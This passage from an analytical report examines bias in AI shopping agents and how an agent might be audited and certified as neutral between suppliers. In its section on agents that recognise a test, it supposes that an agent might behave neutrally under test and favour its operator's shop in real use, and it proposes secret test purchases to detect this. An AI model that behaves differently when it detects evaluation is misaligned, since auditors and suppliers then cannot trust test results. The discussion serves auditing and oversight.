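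Most of that gain came from a few large increases. In three-quarters of the 24 combinations of category and model, the new title made no significant difference. In the rest, it added 9 to 24 points. One mousepad's old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector", and the new one moved the size and the words "Non-Slip Waterproof" towards the front. The mousepad's share rose by 22 points with GPT-4.1 and 5 with Claude, while the 2-point rise with Gemini could have been chance. The product itself hadn't changed, so its rivals lost those sales because of the new title alone.

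Only one seller in each category rewrote its title, so these gains might shrink if every seller did the same. The agents also could not open product details, and the 2025 version left out models that reason at length before answering because they are slower.

### Whether more reasoning removes position bias

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied how much reasoning the agents did across 7,000 sessions with five language models. The agents searched more extensively than human shoppers in field data. A low rank made the agents less likely to inspect a listing, but the effect was smaller than for people.

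Once an agent had inspected the listings, position affected its choice mainly when it used little reasoning. In every model with a penalty for listings in the middle, more reasoning also reduced that penalty. The estimates by Allouah and colleagues therefore probably overstate the position bias of an agent that uses a lot of reasoning before buying.

An operator can therefore affect suppliers' sales by choosing how much the agent reasons. Reasoning costs money, so an operator might give subscribers a careful agent and everyone else a quick one. A seller near the middle of the page would then lose more sales among non-subscribers, even though both groups used the same model. Testing only the careful version would not reveal this difference.

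### What sellers' claims are worth

Buecheler and colleagues calculated price-equivalents for a full set of claims on GPT-4o and a core set on other models, using pairs of headphones. These are the premiums at which five of the models still picked the product half the time:

| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
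| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 10.4% | 1.8% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 22.3% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 0% |

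If the same effect held for kettles, a seller claiming 10,000 customers could charge nearly £4 more than a £30 rival and still be chosen by GPT-4o half the time. A seller claiming 1,000 customers could charge only about 40p more. The claims also differ in wording, so customer numbers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, small sellers can't truthfully make the claims that work best.

The last row compares two ways of stating the same fact. GPT-4o would accept a price 22% higher for a product whose listing said that nine in ten buyers keep it than for a rival whose listing said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". This could matter a lot in an agent that summarises offers before choosing. If the agent's operator described its own kettle by its keep rate and a rival's by its return rate, the wording could decide the sale even if every number was accurate.

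GPT-4o's choices depended partly on whether a claim made sense. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts produced a premium of 1.9%, while one from relevant experts produced 21.6%. Wording mattered less than the choice of claim. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product description produced premiums between 2.3% and 8.0%.

A model can respond to a claim and still show a low premium. Claude Sonnet often chose the expert-recommended product when prices were equal, but stopped preferring it once it cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro showed very high premiums, but these mostly reflect indifference to price, since it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the gap was 10%.

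GPT-4o also showed position bias, choosing the first product in 56% of all trials and in about 65% when the added sentence had little effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product 97% of the time, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparison of models. They also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Most claims had little effect on it, but the claim of 100,000 customers was worth 15.4%.

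The test is much simpler than real shopping. Each model saw two products and could answer only "Left" or "Right". It could not check any claims, and the researchers assumed that all of them were true.

### A known name among identical products

In *Incumbent Advantage*, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose the one real brand over nine invented ones in all 670 valid trials. The requests were in English and Chinese, for skincare products such as moisturiser and sunscreen. In a later experiment with identical specifications, the invented brand won 4% to 6% of the time.

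A small advantage usually overcame the preference for the known brand. When the invented brand's rating was 0.1 stars higher, the models chose it 64% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely, from 92% for GPT-4o mini and 83% for Gemini to only 22% for Claude. The paper's conclusion that an advantage of less than 0.1 stars is enough to overcome the preference is therefore wrong for Claude. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the three models together chose the known brand less than 5% of the time.

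In the same paper, product quality explained 82% of the variation in rankings, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Those shares depend on how much the researchers varied quality. Brand would explain much more in a market where the offers are nearly alike, as with kettles A and B.

A smaller test on USB-C cables and AA batteries found that the known brands, Anker and Duracell, had an advantage there too, as in skincare. Anker was harder to beat. An invented brand with the smallest rating advantage won 43% of the time against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

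Invented evidence worked as well as real quality. When the researchers added claims such as a fictitious clinical trial to the unknown brand's description, it beat the known brand 73% of the time. With warnings of limited stock, it won only 12% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues also found that scarcity had little effect and that claims of expertise had a much larger one. The two teams tested different products, so their agreement makes both results more credible. Exaggerating the claims raised the unknown brand's success rate from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o mini but cut it from 55% to 9% with Claude.

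The last experiment changed how many of the nine invented brands made such claims, while the known brand kept a plain description:

| Invented brands making claims | Known brand's share | Average share for each brand making claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 75% | 4% |
| 9 | 94% | 0.7% |

When only one invented brand made unverified claims, it took most of the sales. When all nine invented brands made them, the claims no longer distinguished them and the models went back to choosing the known brand. Invented brands that made no claims got nothing. The paper likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if nobody did. The comparison is loose, because the invented brands also got nothing when none of them made claims. The known brand had the most to gain from a ban on unverified claims,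 even though it made none.

### Which sites ChatGPT and Gemini read

All these experiments start with offers that researchers chose. The Autorité de la concurrence instead examined where real agents look. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, it asked both ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions about buying electronics, household appliances, transport and hotels. It then asked 200 follow-up questions requesting priced offers for electronics and appliances from French retailers. An AI system generated the questions and the authority's staff checked them.

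ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 306 of the 350 initial questions but cited it for only 2. It consulted Wikipedia for 112 and cited it for 7. A supplier who studied only the citations would miss most of the times ChatGPT consulted these sites. However, a consulted page may not have affected the answer, and the experiment didn't test whether removing Reddit would change ChatGPT's product recommendations.

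The gap was smaller for shops in the 200 follow-up questions. Gemini's data listed the sites it consulted but not which ones it cited.

| Site | ChatGPT consulted | ChatGPT cited | Gemini consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 171 | 0 | 29 or fewer |
| Darty | 68 | 52 | 84 |
| Fnac | 53 | 41 | 99 |
| Boulanger | 47 | 42 | 87 |
| Idealo | 32 | 14 | 174 |
| Cdiscount | 24 or fewer | 24 or fewer | 125 |

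(The opinion gives Reddit's share of ChatGPT's follow-ups as 49%, but 171 out of 200 is 86%.)

A shop's chance of entering the candidate set depended heavily on the agent. Gemini consulted Cdiscount for most follow-ups, while ChatGPT rarely did. Part of the difference is that Gemini ran more than six searches per follow-up and ChatGPT usually ran four. ChatGPT also often translated French questions into English before searching, which led it to more English-language sources. This could disadvantage French sellers even if OpenAI didn't intend it.

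The number of sources also varied by market. The authority counted 42 different sites for ChatGPT and 112 for Gemini across 100 transport questions, but 152 for ChatGPT and 276 for Gemini across only 50 hotel questions.

The authority warns that its results have no statistical significance and shouldn't be treated as formal findings. It used the versions of the agents that software developers connect to, which may behave differently from the public websites and apps. It also expects the method to become outdated as agents start receiving product catalogues directly instead of searching the web.

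### Which findings amount to favouritism

Many of the experiments found sensitivity to details that have little to do with the supplier or the buyer, rather than favouritism. A supplier can lose just as many sales this way, even if nobody intended it.

| Finding | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The known brand wins among identical products | Favouritism towards a supplier | Only the name differs |
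| Some places on the page win more often | Arbitrary sensitivity | Any supplier can end up in a bad place |
| A model update changes the best-seller | Arbitrary sensitivity | The products stay the same |
| Keep rates persuade more than return rates | Arbitrary sensitivity | Both sentences state the same fact |
| Models miss a slightly lower price | Arbitrary sensitivity | Any supplier can be the cheapest |
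| Models reward low prices and high ratings | Neither | Buyers usually want both |
| Agents consult different sites | Neither | The sites differ in content and quality |

Popularity claims are harder to classify. A product with 100,000 customers may well be a safer choice, so giving a true claim some weight isn't arbitrary. An agent that accepts an invented clinical trial fails to protect the buyer, but any seller willing to lie can exploit this failure. Rewritten titles are another mixed case, because a clearer title helps the agent understand the product but also takes sales from equally good rivals.

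An agent's arbitrary sensitivity to a detail, such as the order of the list, becomes favouritism when someone with a stake in the sale controls that detail.

None of these five studies tests whether an agent favours its operator's own offers. The preference for known skincare brands doesn't show this, because the companies that built the models don't own those brands. Two results involve Google's own businesses, but they are weak evidence and point in different directions. Google's Gemini model chose the Fitbit Inspire, a Google product, less often than Claude did. But Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google also owns, for 68 of the French authority's 350 initial questions, while ChatGPT did so for 30. Gemini might favour YouTube because Google owns it, or Google's search technology might find more useful videos. The authority noted that Gemini's public website seems to include more of Google's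 services than the version it tested, so any favouritism towards those services could be greater there.

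## Whether an agent could be certified as neutral

An operator that wants suppliers to trust its agent could ask an outside body to certify it as neutral. The word "neutral" would mean little on its own, because an agent can ignore shops' names in its final choice after a search that left out half the shops. The certifier would have to settle six points first, shown here with invented details for kettles:

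| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Identity-blindness between shops that sell the same product |
| Suppliers | The operator's shop and 40 independent shops that the agent can reach |
| Stages | Search, filtering and the final choice, but not the agent's questions |
| Margin | Exchanging two shops' names changes the agent's choices by less than two percentage points |
| Version | The model, instructions, filters and search sources in use on 1 December |
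| Duration | Three months, or until the operator changes any of these |

The certified version of an agent has to include more than the model, because an operator can change the agent's behaviour just by adding a hint about commissions to its instructions.

The definition of neutrality determines who can supply the evidence. An outsider can test identity-blindness by swapping names. Non-preferencing depends on how buyers respond to each offer, and usually only the operator has enough data on that. Haupt therefore proposes a protocol that the operator carries out itself.

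### Haupt's protocol

The protocol starts with logs. For every offer that the agent surfaces in response to a request, the operator records:

- the ranking policy and the prediction model as they stood at that moment, with a predicted outcome for each place the offer could have taken;
- the features that the operator says it uses directly in the ranking;
- whether the supplier is affiliated with the operator;
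- what the buyer did.

The operator then completes three steps. The first is the proxy screen described earlier, which sets a published limit on how closely a feature may be associated with affiliation. A kettle's capacity would probably pass, but warehouse delivery could probably count only through the prediction.

In the second step, the operator builds a calibrated prediction. It randomises the ranking for a small share of traffic, 0.01% in Haupt's example, to learn how buyers respond to each kind of offer in each position. An operator that can't randomise may instead study events that moved offers for unrelated reasons, such as a change in eligibility rules. In that case, it must publish how much its results depend on its statistical assumptions.

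The third step is the fit test. The operator declares a ranking policy that gives the probability of each order for given features and predictions, then tests whether rankings across the whole platform follow it. Finally, it publishes the thresholds, the calibration results and the fit test as a "Non-Preferencing Card" for each ranking product.

An auditor with the logs could recalculate everything on the card, which is a real strength. But the card's measure of calibration is poor. For place r, it is

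CalErrᵣ = E[(1{R = r} · (Y − μᵣ))²]

where μᵣ is the predicted outcome and 1{R = r} equals 1 when the offer is in place r and 0 otherwise. This mostly measures how much individual buyers differ. Suppose buyers keep 95% of the operator's kettles. When the kettle is in place r, an honest prediction of 95% gives an average error of 0.0475, and an inflated prediction of 99% gives 0.0491. Few readers would notice the difference. The operator should instead publish the average prediction next to the actual keep rate, separately for its own offers and for independent ones, so that anyone could see 99% beside 95%.

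A worse flaw in the fit test is that weak data make it easier to pass. With plentiful data, an operator can also fail over a tiny bias. If the declared policy is to toss a coin between tied shops, an operator with records of ten million ties would almost certainly fail even if its agent picked the operator's shop just 50.1% of the time. An equivalence test would correct both faults.

The formula for the fit test also includes a variable, S, that the paper doesn't define. If S means affiliation, an operator could declare a policy of favouring its own shop and pass the test by following it. The declared policy should depend only on the predictions and the features that passed the screen.

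Certifying a language model is also difficult because nobody can write down the probabilities it will follow. The operator could declare that its policy is whatever the model does, but then the agent would pass automatically. The logs also cover only the offers that the agent surfaced, so if it found offer C and dropped it for having too few reviews, there would be no record of C. The operator would need to log searches and exclusions as well.

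### A million shopping sessions

Certifying that an agent is identity-blind requires no sales data, but it does require many test sessions. With a two-point margin, each product category needs about 10,700 sessions in each of two arms, so 50 categories need about 1.07 million. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a complex agent task costs an average of $1.20 in 2026. At that price, the test would cost about $1.3 million.

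Buying a kettle may be much simpler than EY's average task. At five cents a session, the bill would be about $54,000.

Even in a $1.3 million test, a perfectly neutral agent would have about one chance in 70,000 of passing in all 50 categories. To raise that chance to 90%, the certifier would need about 28,000 sessions per arm, or 2.8 million in total, which would cost $3.4 million at EY's price.

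Real traffic costs less per session, since the buyers are shopping anyway, but randomising only 0.01% of it would collect data very slowly. An agent that handles ten million requests a day would randomise 1,000 of them, and would take almost three years to reach 1.07 million. If one request in a thousand is for a kettle, it would randomise one kettle request a day. Models change within weeks, and an update during the study by Allouah and colleagues changed which products sold best.

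A large operator could solve this by randomising more requests. Randomising about 0.36% of them would produce the same number of sessions in 30 days. If it randomised only among similar offers, few buyers would lose much.

Testing would cost small operators more per request. A large operator that repeated the $1.3 million test every week would spend about $67 million a year, or just under two cents per request. The operator of an agent with 10,000 requests a day would pay about 35 cents per request to run the test just once a year. Mandatory certification could therefore entrench the biggest operators, unless smaller ones were allowed to meet a looser margin or test fewer categories.

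### Agents that recognise a test

Volkswagen showed how a company can pass a test without meeting the standard behind it. It sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven on the road, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015.

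An agent may be able to recognise a test account, which may have no purchase history, send thousands of similar requests and never pay for anything. An operator could write a rule that switches off favouritism for such accounts. A language model might also behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if the operator did not intend it.

An auditor can check how an agent behaves in real use by buying real products through ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the operator. This is expensive, so an auditor would probably combine a few such purchases with the operator's logs. Suppose that when two shops' offers are equally good, an agent splits sales evenly between them under test but gives the operator's shop 56% of sales in real use. The auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by comparing about 1,100 logged purchases where the offers were equally good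 with 1,100 similar test sessions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, recommends protecting audit criteria against gaming. A certifier of shopping agents could publish the method and the margin but keep the products, accounts and dates secret.

Personalisation can hide favouritism without any attempt to cheat the test. If an agent gave supplier A a 20-point advantage with one buyer in 20 and none with the rest, the average gap would be one point. With 31,000 sessions per arm, such an agent would pass a test with a two-point margin 80% of the time. The auditor would need to test different kinds of buyer separately, including people who rarely compare prices, and each group would add to the cost.

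Sellers also adapt after the test. A seller can gain sales by rewriting a product title, and the operator's own shop is unusually well placed to do this because it might see rivals' sales and try out its listings on a new model before release. It could then win more sales even from an agent that passes every name swap. A certificate would need to require that the operator's shop get no information about the model or the market that other sellers lack.

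### What outsiders can show

Outside testers and auditors with access to the operator's systems can establish different things:

| Question | Outside tester | Auditor with logs and system access |
|---|---|---|
| Does A's name beat B's when the offers are identical? | Yes, in a mock shop | Yes, including in real use |
| Does the search leave out B? | Partly, from the sites the agent consults or cites | Yes |
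| Does a hidden code mark the operator's offers? | No | Yes |
| Do fees affect the ranking? | Rarely | Yes, by changing the fee data and rerunning requests |
| Is the predicted keep rate accurate? | No | Yes |
| Does the agent favour A only with certain buyers? | Only for the accounts the tester creates | Yes |
| Are the logs complete? | Yes, with the auditor's help | Not from the logs alone |

One reason to combine log audits with secret test purchases is that the purchases can help check whether the logs are complete. A tester can make purchases in secret and later ask the auditor to find them in the logs. If the operator had left out 5% of its sessions at random, the chance that 100 secret purchases all appeared would be less than 1%.

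### Auditors chosen by the company

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's online safety law, already requires yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

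Search Engine Journal lists the new duties, which include controlling systemic risks, undergoing audits and giving vetted researchers access to data. Neutrality between suppliers isn't on the list, so OpenAI could pass an audit even if ChatGPT favoured some shops. The DSA audits are useful here mainly as evidence of what happens when companies hire their own auditors.

The companies choose and pay their auditors and give them privileged access to internal systems, staff and data, according to AlgorithmWatch. Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

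The social network X used a different firm, FTI Consulting, which criticised how X had assessed the risks of its own service. X declined to act on those findings and hired another auditor, BDO, for the next round. BDO followed an industry group's guidance, which in many cases advises auditors not to give an opinion on matters that the European Commission is investigating. FTI's criticisms concerned such matters, so X's second audit reached no conclusion on them. Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". Changing auditors is legal, and some other audit regimes require it, but an operator could also change auditors to avoid a firm that found favouritism.

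Paid auditors don't always go easy on their clients. FTI also audits Pornhub and has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub kept the firm after the first finding.

The auditors' methods may be a bigger problem than their independence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, which has them inspect documents, interview staff, watch procedures and sometimes repeat them to confirm that the right controls exist at one moment. This works for financial accounts, which stay the same until someone changes them, but it doesn't show what an algorithm does with different users.

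Documents can also be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithm responds, which is also how a supplier-swap test works.

Auditors have also judged the same duties by different standards. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that platforms and auditors had developed their own definitions for recommendation systems, which made the results hard to compare. Certifications of two agents would be just as hard to compare if they used different definitions of "similar offer".

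Summaries of the audits can give opposite impressions. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, counts 79% of opinions in the second round as positive and 6% as negative. The magazine Compact (2026) reports that 19 of the 23 audited services received negative opinions in that round. Both figures can be right if an auditor judges each duty separately and a few failures make the overall opinion negative. A neutrality certificate should therefore give separate results for each stage and product category, because a single verdict would not show where an agent failed.

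To make auditors more independent, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and new ways to pay for audits. For agents, operators could pay into a common fund and a regulator could assign the auditors. The Autorité de la concurrence recommends that public bodies such as PEReN, a French government centre for technical analysis of platforms, run their own experiments on agents. Such a body would avoid the conflict of interest but would still need access to operators' systems.

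### Certificates for comparison sites

The closest legal precedent for a neutrality certificate is the certification of comparison sites for phone and broadband deals. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) requires authorities to certify such a site on request if it meets certain conditions. The site must disclose its owners, use clear and objective criteria, and cover a significant part of the market. It must also be operationally independent of the telecoms companies, "thereby ensuring" that those companies get equal treatment in search results.

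The directive presents equal treatment as a consequence of independence, and independence is much easier to check than a ranking. An operator that owned one of the competing suppliers would have trouble getting a certificate. But independence doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since an independent agent can still favour a famous brand. The European Union rule for electricity comparison sites is worded more strictly and lists independence and equal treatment as separate requirements.

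The *Report on comparison tools and accreditation* (2023) by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, found telecoms comparison tools in 15 countries but a certification process in only five, three of which fully complied with the directive. The difficulties that countries mentioned most included collecting the data and designing and testing the algorithm that orders the offers. Certifying an agent that chooses kettles would be harder, because kettles are less easily compared than phone tariffs, which a program can compare directly on price, data allowance and contract length.

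Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has run an accreditation scheme for price comparison services. An older press release on Wired-Gov lists an initial fee of £11,500 and a renewal fee of £7,000, with large discounts for small and non-profit sites. Sites had to renew after a year and then every 18 months, with spot checks every three months. Ofcom's *Accreditation scheme for price comparison services* (2013) divides the audit into a quick check of outputs, a review of the method and a review of management processes, and covers when a site needs a full re-audit.

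An 18-month certificate suits a site that calculates the cheapest tariff with a fixed formula, but an agent could go through many versions in that time. In April 2021, Ofcom removed some of its more prescriptive requirements so that accredited sites could present results in new ways, according to its *Digital comparison tools for telephone, broadband and pay-TV*. A certifier of agents would face the same pressure to loosen its rules, but new ways of presenting results can also be new ways to steer buyers.

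Current schemes for shopping agents mostly address risks other than bias between suppliers. Mastercard supports a method that lets merchants verify an agent's identity cryptographically. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* reports that Stripe's representative focused on protecting payment details and communicating what the user meant to buy. *ACTS*, a draft standard from Trustmybot.ai, offers certification for agents that stay within their authority and keep auditable records. These measures can help a shop decide whether to accept an order, but they don't help it find out why it didn't receive one.

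### Designs that need less proof

An operator could make its agent easier to certify by keeping ownership and payment data away from every model that searches, asks questions, describes offers or chooses between them. Auditors could then check which systems can read the data, and they already know how to inspect access controls of this kind.

The separation has to cover every stage. In Li's test, a slanted question helped the sponsor even though the choosing model was never told who the sponsor was. A model may also have learned from its training data who owns a well-known shop, so the certifier would still need to run some tests with shop names swapped.

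Payment can also influence which version of the agent the operator releases. Suppose the operator builds ten versions that lean towards or away from its own shop by chance, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points. If it releases whichever version earns the most, and earnings depend mainly on its own shop's sales, the chosen version will lean about three points towards that shop on average. This can happen even if none of the models is given payment data. The people who train and select models should therefore not see revenue figures for each supplier.

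When shops sell the same product, the operator could have a short program choose between them instead of the model. The program would compare the total price and delivery date, and choose at random if both matched. An auditor could read the program and check in the logs that the agent had used it. The operator would also have to give the auditor its random numbers in advance, so that it couldn't repeat the draw until its own shop won. This would settle the choice between A and B, but not between either of them and C.

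A narrow claim is easier to prove than a general one. Showing that an agent meets a two-point margin in one category takes about 21,400 sessions, or $26,000 at $1.20 each. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a similarly limited claim for travel agents that run on language models. A simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once after a sales message from a model told that it sells for commission and once after a plain list of facts. The difference in how often travellers accept measures the steering. Liu words the main result for a compliance report, stating that the sales message produced 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 sessions.

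Even that sentence is broader than the evidence. The figure comes from a net gain of 11 acceptances in 143 pairs, and Liu used trips that the travellers were close to accepting or refusing, where a message matters most. When a different model played the traveller, the figure was 3.5. A more accurate claim would refer to "100 close decisions by this simulated traveller". A kettle certificate would need the same care, because its holder might advertise a neutral agent when the certifier had tested only ties between shops.

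Continuous monitoring could replace the single large test. An auditor who ran 500 swap sessions a day at $1.20 each would spend about $219,000 a year. Each day's sessions would have an 80% chance of detecting a sudden gap of about 12.5 points. Smaller gaps would take longer to detect, but a month of results would give a 90% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.3 points. A 5% daily risk of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so an alarm should lead to a larger test before anyone accuses the operator.

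A public dashboard could show these results by date, version, stage and product category. Suppliers could then see whether a fall in their sales coincided with a change in the agent, and an operator couldn't publish only its best month. Scott and Jahangir describe a public library of DSA reports, but they warn that its search can miss relevant passages that use different terms, and that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. A dashboard with the same measurements for every agent would be easier to use than such a library and would reflect actual behaviour more closely.

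Buecheler and colleagues have released their test listings, logs and code as a benchmark. This lets others repeat the test, but it also lets an operator train its model to pass. A dashboard could use new listings in each round and publish them after the round ends.
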